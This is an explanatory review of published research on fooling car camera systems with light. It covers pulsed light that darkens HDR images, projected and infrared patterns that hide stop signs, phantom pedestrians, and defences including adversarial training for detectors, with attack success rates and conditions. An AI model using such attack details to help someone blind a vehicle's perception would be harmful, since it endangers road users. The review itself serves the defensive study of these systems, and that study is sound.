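A single exposure can rarely capture both a headlamp and a dark kerb. A camera with temporal HDR therefore takes a short exposure for bright areas and a longer one for dark areas, then merges them. Many methods first divide each reading by its exposure time, so that the two readings become estimates of the same scene brightness.

Suppose a patch of dark road sends the sensor 1 unit of light per millisecond. A 2 ms exposure records 2 units and a 20 ms exposure records 20, so dividing by exposure time gives an estimate of 1 for both. If a pulse adds 40 units during the long exposure and misses the short one, the readings become 2 and 60, and the estimates become 1 and 3. Software that weights the two estimates equally then computes a brightness of 2, twice the true value.

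Domeke and colleagues explain how a pulse of light can make the picture too dark rather than too bright. The last stage of merging compresses the range of brightness to fit a display. If the merged data make the scene appear much brighter than it is, this stage may darken the whole picture, and areas that received little of the pulse end up darker than they would have been without it.

Saturation is a second possible explanation. If the sensor in the example cannot record more than 50 units, the pulse pushes the long exposure to its maximum, and the software may discard that reading as unusable. That leaves only the short exposure, with 2 units of light from the road. A short exposure has plenty of detail by day, but at night it may contain little except noise. The long exposure, which captures the detail in dark areas, is also more likely to overlap a pulse because it lasts longer.

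### The FLASH experiments

Domeke and colleagues tested this with an attack they call FLASH. They recorded footage from seven cameras in a dark room under four conditions: pulsed light, steady light of matched strength, flashes at random frequencies, and no added light. They tested an eighth camera, a comma 3X driver assistance device, separately in a car. They called a frame extremely darkened if it was at least 80% darker than the matching frame from a control recording.

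| Camera | Extremely darkened frames, compared with steady light | Extremely darkened frames, compared with random flashing | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Darkness in some frames |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Darkness across the whole picture |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Brightening or darkening, depending on the control |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (HDR off) | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |
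| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Brightening or slight darkening, depending on the control |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Brightening |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Loss of contrast in parts of the picture |

The controls are a strength of the study because they separate the effect of timing from the effect of shining a bright light at a camera. But they also make the headline percentages easy to misread, because darkening is measured against steady light. In one comparison of Wyze recordings, the median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under FLASH. By those figures, the picture with no added light is 84% darker than the one under steady light and would count as extremely darkened. The 33.7% figure therefore means that well-timed pulses left many frames dark when the same amount of steady light would have brightened them, not that a third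 of frames were far darker than an ordinary night picture from the same camera.

On the iPhone, by contrast, half the frames were extremely dark compared with steady light, yet the median frame was brighter, so the picture must have swung between dark and bright. A detector might handle these swings better than constant darkness because some frames remain bright, though those frames may suffer from glare.

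It is also unclear how much of the darkening comes from HDR. The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera took single exposures, yet 27.0% of its frames were at least 50% darker than under steady light. Extreme darkening was rare on that camera, which fits the idea that merging exposures makes the problem worse. But Domeke and colleagues could not see which exposures the pulses had hit in the commercial cameras, or how the software processed those exposures.

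In another test, the Wyze camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp, its normal response to poor visibility, in all 10 FLASH trials. It did so in none of the 10 trials with steady light or the 10 with random flashing. This is good evidence that the camera's software treated the scene as dark despite the added light. However, the study gives no count for the room without added light, where the camera might also have switched on its lamp.

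The in-car test ran OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, on the comma 3X. The car was parked, with the light three metres in front of the camera. OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked it. Under FLASH it showed neither. In the exported video, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23.0% of frames, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with its background fell by 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter instead, with glare around them. Some frames also had a dark horizontal band, which seems more likely to come from a rolling shutter than from HDR merging.

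A missing path on the screen could mean that the detector lost the cone, that the planner rejected a strange image, or something else. Domeke and colleagues measured camera output and what the screen displayed, but not detector accuracy for any of the eight cameras, so their results do not show how many objects a detector would miss. The effect also faded quickly in less favourable conditions. On the iPhone, the change in brightness at eight metres was about a fifth of that at two metres, and a modest amount of room light nearly removed it.

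### Dropping the bad exposure

If one exposure differs from the rest, the camera could leave it out. Domeke and colleagues propose a defence that compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference, and gives little or no weight in the merge to an exposure that deviates too far. They tested it on simulated night scenes with three exposures each, and corrupted the longest one. The defence rejected the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the brightness of the merged picture fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

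The perfect score in this test is less impressive because the corruption was always in the same place and affected only one exposure. If pulses hit two of the three exposures, the filter might have no uncorrupted majority to rely on. Sudden but harmless changes of light, such as headlamps coming round a bend, could also make it discard good data. The prototype took about 109 ms per merged picture, too slow for a camera running at 30 frames a second, which allows 33 ms, though Domeke and colleagues had not optimised the code. They tested the filter only on night scenes and in their own software. A carmaker would need to build it into the camera's firmware, because the separate exposures no longer exist by the time the detector receives a frame. Some newer sensors avoid the problem by capturing bright and dark detail at the same moment.

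### What could retraining recover?

Retraining can help only if the object can still be distinguished from its background in the frame, and stripes often leave enough of the image visible for that. In the overlay experiment by Köhler and colleagues, finer stripes hid more objects even though the laser lit the same total area of the image at every flicker rate. If lost pixels were the whole problem, stripe width should have mattered much less. It seems more likely that fine stripes confuse the detector by adding edges that belong to no object, and training on striped images might reduce this kind of error.

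Darkened frames are a harder case. Suppose a car and the road behind it have pixel values of 110 and 100. If the picture loses 80% of its brightness, the values become 22 and 20, and a detector trained on dark images may still find the edge if the noise is low. If it loses 98%, both values round to 2, so the car and the road are identical in the file and the detector can only infer the car from its surroundings. Training it to report cars more readily on that evidence would produce more false detections on empty roads.

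A detector that also uses earlier frames could keep track of a car through a few dark frames, at least when the darkness is intermittent, as it was on the iPhone. It could not do this through a long run of dark frames, or if the car first appeared while the picture was dark. When the camera discards detail while merging exposures, a fix inside the camera is more promising, because the short exposures may still hold a faint image of the car that is missing from the finished frame.

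## How do projected, laser and infrared light change what is detected?

A steady light can also mislead a detector. A projector, a laser or an infrared lamp can cast a constant pattern onto an object, altering its colours and edges in every frame. Exposure timing, which is decisive for striped and pulsed light, matters much less for steady light. The main limit is the pattern's brightness relative to the daylight, street lighting or headlamps already falling on the object.

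### Why projected patterns fade in daylight

A projector can add light to a surface but cannot take any away. For one colour channel, the camera's reading from a patch of surface is roughly:

reading = k × r × (A + P)

Here A is the ambient light on the patch, P is the projected light, r is the share of that colour the surface reflects, and k depends on the lens and exposure. The darkest reading an attacker can produce is k × r × A, when the projector is dark at that spot. The brightest is k × r × (A + Pmax), where Pmax is the most light the projector can deliver. The brightest reading is 1 + Pmax / A times the darkest, so the attacker can change the reading by a smaller factor as the ambient light grows.

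*SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) used a projector that put about 800 lux of white light on a stop sign. In a dim hall with 120 lux of ambient light, the brightest part of the projected pattern receives 7.7 times as much light as areas lit only by ambient light. At 600 lux of ambient light, it receives 2.3 times as much. On a sunny day with 18,000 lux, it would receive only 4% more.

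The sign's paint also limits the colors an attacker can produce with a projector. Suppose the red part of the sign reflects 50% of red light and 5% of blue, while the white lettering reflects 80% of both. The ambient light supplies 120 units in each channel, and the projector adds 800 units of blue. The lettering reflects 96 units of red and 736 of blue, so it looks vivid blue. The red paint reflects 60 units of red and only 46 of blue, so it looks dull purple. Lovisotto and colleagues found a similar difference on their real sign, where the white areas could take on blue tones but the red areas mostly stayed some shade of red. A printed sticker, by contrast, can be black or white whatever lies under it.

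### A stop sign under a projector

Lovisotto and colleagues wanted to make networks miss a stop sign by projecting light onto it. They filmed the sign under a set of test colours, trained a small network to predict how the sign would look under any projection, and used those predictions to compute a pattern to project against each target network. They had full access to all four targets: two object detectors (YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN) and two traffic-sign classifiers, named after the datasets LISA and GTSRB.

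The table gives the share of frames in which each network failed to detect a stop sign when the pattern was computed for that same network. The second column is the ratio from the formula above.

| Ambient light | Brightest/darkest ratio | YOLOv3 (detector) | Mask R-CNN (detector) | GTSRB (classifier) | LISA (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
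| 300 lux | 3.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 600 lux | 2.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

(Another table in the same paper gives somewhat higher figures for the classifiers at 600 lux, 12.8% and 69.1%, without explaining the difference.)

The projector attack nearly always worked in dim light, and every network recovered as the ambient light increased, though at very different rates. At 300 lux, YOLOv3 still missed the sign in almost every frame, while Mask R-CNN had largely recovered. This may be because Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, as Lovisotto and colleagues noticed, and a pattern projected inside the sign leaves the outline in place. Mask R-CNN was also up to 14 times slower, so a carmaker could not simply replace YOLOv3 with it. The LISA classifier missed a few stop signs even without the projector, so its figures slightly overstate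 the effect of the projected light.

Even 600 lux is fairly dim for the outdoors. Lovisotto and colleagues put the light at sunrise or sunset on a clear day at about 400 lux, so an attacker with this projector would be limited to dusk, dawn, night and very dull days. A stronger projector would work in brighter conditions, but by the formula, keeping the same ratio in twice the ambient light takes twice the projected light.

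The researchers also drove a car towards the sign shortly before sunset, at 10 to 15 km/h with dipped headlamps, reusing patterns computed indoors. From about 18 to 7 metres away, both classifiers failed in every frame, and both detectors failed in more than 77% of frames. The indoor results therefore held for a moving car in similar light, at least at low speed. Main-beam headlamps would have weakened the pattern, but the researchers did not test them.

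The patterns carried over less well from one kind of network to another. At 120 lux, the pattern computed for YOLOv3 also hid the sign from Mask R-CNN, another detector, in 73.4% of frames. It fooled the LISA classifier in only 21.5% of frames and never fooled the GTSRB classifier.

SentiNet, a defence that Lovisotto and colleagues tested on the two classifiers, looks for the small region that most influences the classifier's decision. It pastes that region onto other images and raises an alarm if their labels change too. This method suits stickers, which concentrate their influence in one place. A projection can cover the whole sign, leaving no small region to cut out, and the attack escaped detection in roughly 93% to 100% of the frames tested, even though its patterns were not adapted to SentiNet. Adversarial training on classifiers stopped many more of the projections, but the researchers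 tested it only against patterns computed for the undefended networks and acknowledge that they did not evaluate an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### Projected pictures of objects that are not there

A projector can also add an object to a scene. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a team that included Ben Nassi, later one of the PaniCar researchers, projected an image of a person onto the ground. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues mention this attack in *Invisible Reflections*, their study of infrared lasers.

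A phantom differs from the stop-sign attack because the detector classifies the image correctly. The detector was trained to find people in photographs, and a projected picture of a person looks like one of those photographs. The attacker needs a recognisable picture and a surface dark enough to show it, but doesn't need access to the network or an optimised pattern. The error occurs afterwards, when the planning software treats every detected object as solid.

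In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues describe attacks that show an image too briefly for people to notice. An image shown for a tenth of a second appears in about three frames of a camera running at 30 frames a second. A car's software could ignore any object that is visible for less than half a second, but it would then wait half a second before braking for a real pedestrian who steps into the road. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 7 metres in that time.

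Other sensors offer a better check, since a lidar aimed at a projected person measures only flat road. A car with only cameras can use geometry. On level ground, anything lying flat on the road appears below the horizon in the image, however far away it is, while a standing adult taller than the camera's mounting height reaches above it. If the detector labels a figure as an adult but the whole figure is below the horizon, the detection is suspicious. This check fails on hills and for small children, and an attacker who knew about it could project the figure onto a wall or the back of a van. It would make the attack slightly harder but wouldn't establish whether the object is real.

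### Visible laser beams and spots

Attackers who edit image files can change every pixel separately, which means setting more than half a million numbers for YOLOv3's usual input of 416 by 416 pixels in three colours. A laser beam crossing a picture can be described with only about five numbers: its colour, position, angle, width and brightness. A round spot needs even fewer. Sunlight reflected from a mirror can be described similarly, by the size, colour and position of the bright shape it adds to a surface.

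Using so few numbers limits the patterns an attacker can make, but it makes an effective one easy to find. The attacker draws a simulated beam on a photograph of the target, runs the network and notes the confidence score. They then change one or more of the numbers, keep the change if the score falls, and repeat. A black-box attacker can do this. However, the search depends on an accurate simulation, and a real beam may look different after passing through a camera lens.

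*Adversarial Laser Beam* (2021) and *Adversarial Laser Spot* (2023) are two attacks with visible lasers. Sato and colleagues object that earlier attacks of this kind used light people could see and had not been shown to work from a moving car. A pattern tuned to one scene may also need retuning as the scene changes. In *Blinded by the Beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) avoided retuning by fixing the pattern in advance. Their version of the beam attack adds bright streaks to the picture, and their version of the spot attack adds neon-green circles. They found that even fixed patterns made object recognition less accurate and disrupted the combination of camera and lidar data.

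The defence in the same study checks the image for traces of the laser. Simple filters and colour analysis can detect obvious streaks and circles, while fainter patterns require geometric analysis. The combined system identified attacks with more than 90% accuracy in real time on a compact computer. This is promising because a defence for cars has to run on modest hardware. But a single accuracy figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms, and false alarms matter more for a camera that is almost never exposed to a laser.

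The fixed patterns also make the defence's task easier, because it can learn to recognise green circles and straight streaks. An adaptive attacker would search for beams that both mislead the object detector and pass the laser check, and accuracy on fixed patterns does not show how well the defence would work against such beams.

### Infrared light that only the camera records

Drivers can see a projected pattern or a green laser spot and may take over from the car, but they cannot see infrared light, so it gives them no such warning. Ordinary image sensors do respond to infrared wavelengths slightly longer than red. Most cameras block this light with a filter to keep colours natural, but cameras that rely on infrared at night do without one. Sato and colleagues explain that the red, green and blue filters over the pixels let some infrared through, so it appears as a false colour, usually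 purple, magenta or orange.

It is unclear how many cars are exposed, because manufacturers seldom publish whether their cameras have the filter. Sato and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that the Tesla Model 3's cameras lack it. In their tests, they used four infrared-sensitive cameras, including an automotive camera whose filter had been removed.

One attack shines an infrared laser onto a traffic sign. Because the attacker aims at the sign rather than the car, the laser can stay still while cars drive past. The attack worked indoors and outdoors from up to 25 metres away. Four numbers describe the spot: its two coordinates on the sign, its diameter and its power. The researchers photographed real spots at several sizes and powers, used software to fill in the values between them, and searched for the combination that most reduced the network's confidence in the correct sign.

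Indoors, the optimised spots succeeded in every trial against every detector and classifier in the main test, on both a stop sign and a speed limit sign. Spots at random positions never fooled either detector on the stop sign, so optimisation clearly mattered there. On the speed limit sign, random spots fooled one version of Faster R-CNN in 60% of trials and another in 100%. The second version was already a weak detector, with an mAP of only 18.3 on clean images, so its 100% failure rate under the optimised attack on this sign is little evidence that optimisation helped.

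The results for detectors also depended on distance. Sato and colleagues tuned the spot with the camera 6 metres from the stop sign, then moved the camera. Faster R-CNN missed the sign at every distance from 4 to 7 metres. YOLOv3 missed it every time at 6 metres but never at 4, 5 or 7. YOLOv5 missed it in all trials at 6 and 7 metres, in 90% at 5 metres and in only 10% at 4 metres. An approaching car passes through all these distances, so a car using YOLOv3 would probably detect the sign before and after the 6-metre point. A spot tuned for several distances might work better.

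The study's best-known outdoor result, a success rate of at least 80.5% from a moving vehicle, comes from sign classifiers, although the lowest figure in the detailed results is 80%. The researchers drove towards the signs from 12 metres away at 5 to 13 km/h and counted the frames that the classifier mislabelled. Most combinations of sign, classifier and speed had success rates well above the minimum, and many reached 100%. Sato and colleagues conclude that in a two-step system the detector may still find the sign correctly while the classifier misreads it.

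The same additive formula applies to infrared and visible light, so daylight weakens this attack too. For the daytime tests, the researchers moved the laser closer to the sign and worked at about 980 lux, far below full sunshine. They expect the attack to fail in strong sun without a much more powerful laser, which they could not test safely.

Their purpose-built defence looks for speckle, a fine grain of bright and dark dots. Speckle appears when a laser hits a slightly rough surface, such as a traffic sign, and the scattered waves interfere with each other. The defence first picks out areas of the sign with the false colours that infrared produces in that camera. It then raises an alarm if brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel in more than 1% of that area.

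On daytime images, it caught 96% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 2.7% of clean signs. At night, when the attack is easiest, it caught 92% and raised a false alarm on 6.7%. Each figure comes from only 75 images, so the false alarms were two images by day and five at night. The researchers took the colour ranges from the same camera in their outdoor experiments, and a different camera would need new ranges. They did not report testing against an adaptive attacker, who might blur the speckle or use light that does not produce it.

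### Why a certified defence approved wrong labels

Sato and colleagues also tested PatchCleanser, a certified defence for image classifiers, meaning that it comes with a mathematical guarantee if certain assumptions hold. PatchCleanser assumes that the attacker has altered one region of the image, no larger than a known size. It covers part of the image with a blank mask, runs the classifier, and repeats this with masks in other positions and with pairs of masks. When a mask hides the whole altered region, the classifier receives only clean pixels and should give the right label. If every pair of masks leads to the same label, PatchCleanser treats the agreement as a sign that no small patch caused that label.

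Masking defences assume that a classifier still gives the right label when part of the image is missing. This is usually true of a photograph of a dog, which remains recognisable with one ear covered, but it can fail for speed limit signs, which may differ by only half a digit. Covering or altering the left side of the 3 in "35" can make it look like "85", so the mask itself can cause the error. In one of the study's examples, all 36 combinations of two masks made the classifier label a stop sign as a yield sign.

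In a test with simulated laser spots, Sato and colleagues found that PatchCleanser approved a wrong label for 13% of clean signs and 54% of attacked ones. The overall figure of 33.5% is the average of these two rates, not the share of infrared attacks that succeeded. The masks in this test were slightly smaller than the spots, so PatchCleanser's guarantee did not cover the attacked images. Masks large enough to cover a spot hid more of the sign, which raised the rates to 29% for clean signs and 71% for attacked ones, an average of 50%.

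In one case, the defence itself caused the errors. Without PatchCleanser, one classifier classified every attacked stop sign correctly, because the researchers had limited the size of the spot. With the smaller masks, PatchCleanser classified none of these signs correctly and approved a wrong label for 90% of them.

These tests do not contradict PatchCleanser's guarantee, which applies only to images that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. A car on the road has no access to the correct label, so it can check only whether the labels agree. Agreement is a poor substitute when masks often make the classifier mistake one sign for another. The attackers did not adapt their attacks to PatchCleanser, and it also approved wrong labels for clean signs. These results concern classifiers reading cropped signs. A certified defence for detectors would face a different problem,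 since a stop sign partly hidden in a street scene may still be easy to find.

### Infrared patterns without a laser

Zimmer and colleagues replaced the laser with an ordinary infrared lamp and a patterned film. The lamp tints the sign except where the pattern blocks its light, so the camera records a mosaic of tinted and untinted squares. The mosaic gives the attacker far more freedom than a single round spot does, enough for targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance.

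The researchers modelled the tint with a version of the additive formula:

new value = old value + s × old red value

Each colour channel has its own measured factor s, which is largest for red and falls as the ambient light increases. If a grey pixel has values of 100, 100 and 100, and the factors are 0.6 for red and 0.2 for green and blue, the tinted pixel becomes 160, 120 and 120, a reddish grey. The attack is again a black-box one, in which a search program tries random arrangements of blocked squares and keeps those that bring the network closer to the desired error.

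The table gives attack success rates from simulations on images. An attack on either of the two detectors succeeded if the detector missed the sign altogether, and an attack on the classifier succeeded if it classified a stop sign as a speed limit chosen by the attacker.

| Ambient light | YOLOv8 (detector) | Faster R-CNN (detector) | GTSRB classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 76.4% |
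| 2,000 lux | 100% | 100% | 69.2% |
| 4,000 lux | 95.4% | 91.9% | 15.1% |
| 5,000 lux | 84.5% | 56.3% | 1.3% |

Hiding a sign from a detector was much easier than making a classifier give a chosen wrong label. At 10 lux, the search needed about three attempts on average to hide a sign from YOLOv8, compared with 376 for the classifier. The detectors also remained vulnerable in far brighter ambient light than in the projector experiments. However, the two studies used different light sources, and the ratio of added to ambient light matters, so this difference does not show that infrared is inherently stronger. The physical tests stopped at about 1,100 lux, so the results for brighter conditions come from simulation.

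With real signs and a stationary camera 7 metres away, all ten patterns hid the sign from the detector, both indoors and outdoors at about 1,000 lux. From a moving car, the detector missed the sign in 79.8% of frames at 10 km/h and 85.7% at 30 km/h. It may have missed some of these frames without the attack, because YOLOv8 scored only 64.9% mAP on its dataset (at an IoU threshold of 0.5), and Zimmer and colleagues do not report how often it missed an unlit sign on the same approach. The classifiers gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen in 84.5% to 99.4% of frames, depending on the signs and the speed. In one recording the wrong label held in all but one of 163 frames, so a defence that looks for labels changing from frame to frame would find almost no changes.

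The speckle defence should not work here either, since light from a lamp produces no strong speckle. Zimmer and colleagues could not test this because they could not obtain the defence's code. They tried another defence, covering a sign with film that absorbs infrared, but this made the sign harder to recognise in ordinary light.

Their own defence counts shapes. A normal traffic sign contains a few simple ones, while the infrared mosaic adds many small patches and edges. The defence runs Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that divides an image into separate regions, and treats the sign as attacked if the number of regions exceeds a threshold. On photographs from a stationary camera, it reached an F1 score of 99%. F1 combines precision, here the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of attacks caught:

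F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is less impressive than it sounds because the stationary test had 400 attacked images and only 54 clean ones. A program that raised an alarm on every image would have 88% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 94%. In the moving-car test, the defence's F1 fell to 85%, while an alarm on every frame would score 83%. The defence is far more useful than such a program because it raised an alarm on only about 3.4% of the clean frames in the moving-car test, but it missed 25.3% of the attacked ones. At 30 frames a second, it would also raise roughly one false alarm per second while a clean sign is in view, unless the software combines several frames before reacting.

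The best threshold was 22 regions for the stationary camera but 9 for the moving car, probably because distant signs are small and the model finds fewer regions in them. Zimmer and colleagues chose both thresholds using the same images on which they then measured performance, so results would probably be worse on new roads and with new cameras. Segment Anything is also a large model, and the researchers do not report whether it could process images as fast as a car's camera captures them.

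Zimmer and colleagues found that smoothing the image, a more general defence, reduced the success rate of an attack on the GTSRB classifier from 95.2% to between 61.8% and 67.7%. They present shape counting as clearly better, but they tested it on photographs of real attacks and tested smoothing on simulated ones. Running both defences on the same images would give a fairer comparison.

The paper reports no adaptive attack on the shape counter, although its simulations suggest an obvious one. At 2,000 lux, reducing the maximum number of blocked squares from 192 to 16 lowered the attack's success rate only from 100% to 98.3% against YOLOv8, and from 100% to 96.7% against Faster R-CNN. A pattern with so few squares would probably add fewer regions to the count, and an attacker could compute the count during the search and reject any pattern above the threshold.

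## How does adversarial training work for an object detector?

Adversarial training changes the detector itself, whereas defences such as speckle detection and shape counting inspect an image for signs of an attack. During training, software alters each image in the way that most increases the current network's errors, and the network learns to find the objects anyway. Nearly all research on this method for detectors concerns digital attacks, in which the attacker edits the image file, usually with changes that are hard to see.

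### The min-max objective

Training a detector means adjusting its weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss. The loss measures how far the detector's boxes and labels are from the correct ones. Ordinary training reduces the loss on photographs as they are. Adversarial training reduces it on the worst version of each photograph that a fixed limit allows:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

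Here x is a training image and y its correct boxes and labels. The detector with weights θ is f_θ, and L is the loss. The alteration δ contains one number for each colour value of each pixel, and the detector receives x + δ. The most that any single value may change is ε, and studies of detectors often set ε to 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

The attacker tries to solve the maximum inside the brackets, while the trainer tries to solve the minimum outside them. Neither can be solved exactly in practice. Even a small colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values, far too many to try every combination of changes, so the trainer needs a quick way to find a nearly worst-case change.

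### One training step

The usual way is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss when an attacker uses it. The software runs the detector on the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each value, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss, and how steeply. The software moves every value a small fixed distance in its harmful direction:

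x_new = P( x_old + α × sign(gradient) )

The step size is α, and sign keeps only the direction, plus or minus. P is the projection. If a value has moved more than ε from the original or left the range from 0 to 255, P returns it to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a value starts at 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and increasing it raises the loss every time. It moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. The software recomputes the gradient before each step because the direction that raises the loss for one pixel can change as other pixels change.

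After perhaps ten such steps the software has an attacked image. It then performs an ordinary training update on that image, with the original boxes and labels as the correct answer:

θ_new = θ_old − γ × (gradient of the loss with respect to the weights)

The learning rate γ sets the size of the update. Because the update changes the detector, an alteration that was nearly the worst for the old weights may be harmless to the new ones. The software therefore attacks the next batch of images from scratch, using the updated weights. Generating new attacks throughout training distinguishes adversarial training in the strict sense from fine-tuning on a fixed set of attacked images.

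### Two losses that can conflict

A classifier's loss measures only whether the label is right, while a detector's loss usually adds a second term for how far the boxes are from the true ones. Zhang and Wang (2019) found in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* that images altered to raise one of these losses also worsened the other task, which makes sense because both tasks share the same underlying network, the backbone. But the gradients of the two losses differed in size and often in direction, so the most harmful change for one loss was not the most harmful for the other.

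An image with only two pixels illustrates the conflict. Suppose the classification gradient is (0.6, 0.2), the placement gradient is (−0.5, 0.3), and each pixel may change by at most 1. The attacker can follow either gradient:

| Gradient followed | Change to the pixels | Classification loss | Placement loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | (+1, +1) | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Placement | (−1, +1) | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

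The two tasks' gradients have the same sign at the second pixel and opposite signs at the first. Attacking one task therefore makes the detector slightly better at the other.

Zhang and Wang's method makes both attacked images, computes the total loss on each, and trains the detector on the one with the higher loss. In the example, that is the image made from the classification gradient, because its loss of 0.6 exceeds the other's 0.4. On another photograph, the placement attack might produce the higher loss, so over many images the detector trains on both kinds of attack.

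A simpler method would add the two gradients and follow the sum. In the example the sum is (0.1, 0.5), which leads to the change (+1, +1) and the same rise of 0.6. The example therefore explains the rule without showing that it is better. If losses really rose in straight lines, following the sum could never do worse. Real losses curve, however, and the sum for the first pixel is only the 0.1 left over after 0.6 and −0.5 nearly cancel. A direction based on such a small remainder could easily be wrong by the end of a full-sized step. Zhang and Wang blame interference between the gradients for the weakness of the simpler method, and their case rests on experiments with SSD on PASCAL VOC, with ε = 8:

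| Images used in training | Clean mAP | mAP under classification attack | mAP under placement attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Classification attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Placement attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Attacks on the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| The worse of the two attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Training on the worse attack beat training on the summed loss in every column, by more than 9 points on clean images. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) supports the rule with a different training method. In its tests, attacking the total loss worked no better than attacking classification alone, so its method also makes one image per loss and keeps only one of them.

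For speed, Zhang and Wang trained with attacks that took a single step of size ε from a random starting point, instead of the several small steps PGD would use. Detectors trained on one kind of attack kept roughly the same accuracy as the attacker took more steps, while the ordinary detector's accuracy fell towards zero. This suggests that the training did not teach them to resist only crude, one-step attacks. The method also helped against two attacks not used in training, raising mAP from 0.3 to 28.5 under DAG and from 6.6 to 44.9 under RAP.

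These gains start from a very low level. An ordinary detector drops to about 4 mAP when an attacker may change each value by no more than 2. An adversarially trained detector does far better, but at 29 mAP it still makes many mistakes under attack, and it loses a third of its accuracy on clean images.

### Crowded images, mixed kernels and robust backbones

The total loss can also be a poor measure of an attack when an image contains many objects. An attack can raise the total by making one pedestrian's loss very large, or by concentrating on the most common class, while leaving everything else detectable. Training on such an image teaches the detector little about the objects the attack did not affect.

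Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, capped each object's classification and placement losses, so that an attack gains nothing by worsening a detection whose losses have already reached the cap. They also averaged the loss within each class before averaging across classes. If an image has nine candidate boxes matched to pedestrians and one matched to a cyclist, the cyclist's box has a tenth of the weight in a plain average and half in the class-wise average, so an attack gains much more by disrupting the cyclist's detection.

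In their results for SSD, "attacked" means a ten-step PGD attack on the classification loss:

| Training | VOC clean mAP | VOC attacked mAP | COCO clean mAP | COCO attacked mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2 | 1.2 | 45.1 | 3.0 |
| Zhang and Wang's method, fast version | 46.6 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| Capped losses, no class averaging | 51.8 | 22.9 | 21.1 | 10.0 |
| Capped losses with class averaging | 51.3 | 22.4 | 23.7 | 14.2 |

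Averaging by class made no useful difference on VOC, where most images contain few classes, but helped on the more varied COCO. The gain over the 2019 method is modest, and Chen and colleagues measured it against their own version of that method because no official code was available. Robustness also remained very uneven across classes. Under their class-wise attack on VOC, the class-wise detector had an average precision of 43.5 for cars, 31.6 for people and 3.3 for cows. A carmaker would need the figures for each class, because a detector with an acceptable mean can still miss almost every object in one class.

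Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, investigated why adversarially trained detectors lose accuracy on clean images. When they trained a detector made with Zhang and Wang's method a little further on a batch of attacked images, its loss rose on most clean ones. Training on clean images also raised the loss on attacked ones, though by less. In the first few layers, the two kinds of image sometimes produced weight gradients that pointed in opposite directions, so any update that reduced the loss on one kind increased it on the other. The conflict was worse for classifying objects than for placing boxes.

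Their detector, RobustDet, uses partly separate weights for clean and attacked images. A small network, the discriminator, first examines the image for signs of alteration. Its output determines how each layer mixes several kernels, the banks of weights applied across the image. Training also rewards internal features from which another network could reconstruct the clean image. Dong and colleagues report much better robustness than ordinary SSD and similar clean accuracy. SSD scored 77.5 mAP on clean VOC images and 1.8 on attacked ones. The design depends on the discriminator, but Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* that later research found it helps mainly against strong alterations and less against weak ones. An attacker who knows the design could also try to make the discriminator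 classify an attacked image as clean.

Robust pretraining applies adversarial training to the backbone before the detector itself is trained. Most detectors start from a backbone that has already learned to classify photographs. If that backbone learned from attacked photographs, the detector starts with features that are harder to disrupt, and its architecture needn't change. Winter and colleagues describe this as highly effective, though they report no mAP figures for it. The approach is consistent with Zhang and Wang's observation that a weakness in the backbone affects both classification and localization. It could also save computation, since several detectors can reuse one robust backbone.

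### Do attacks transfer to transformer detectors?

Comparing defences across these papers is hard because the attacks, limits and images differ. In February 2026, Winter and colleagues published a benchmark that runs four attacks against seven detectors under the same conditions. All seven detectors were trained on COCO, and the test images come from PASCAL VOC 2007. The attacks alter the whole digital image, and the benchmark excludes adversarial patches and physical attacks.

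The four attacks are designed to cause different errors. CAA and EBAD make a detector mislabel objects. OSFD distorts the network's internal features, so objects may vanish, appear or change class. PhantomSponges adds one fixed pattern to every image to create phantom objects. Besides mAP, the benchmark measures how well the detector finds objects regardless of class, and what share of true objects it both finds and labels correctly. On YOLOv3, EBAD reduced the first of these two measures by 19.5% and the second by 51.0%, which confirms that it mostly corrupts labels.

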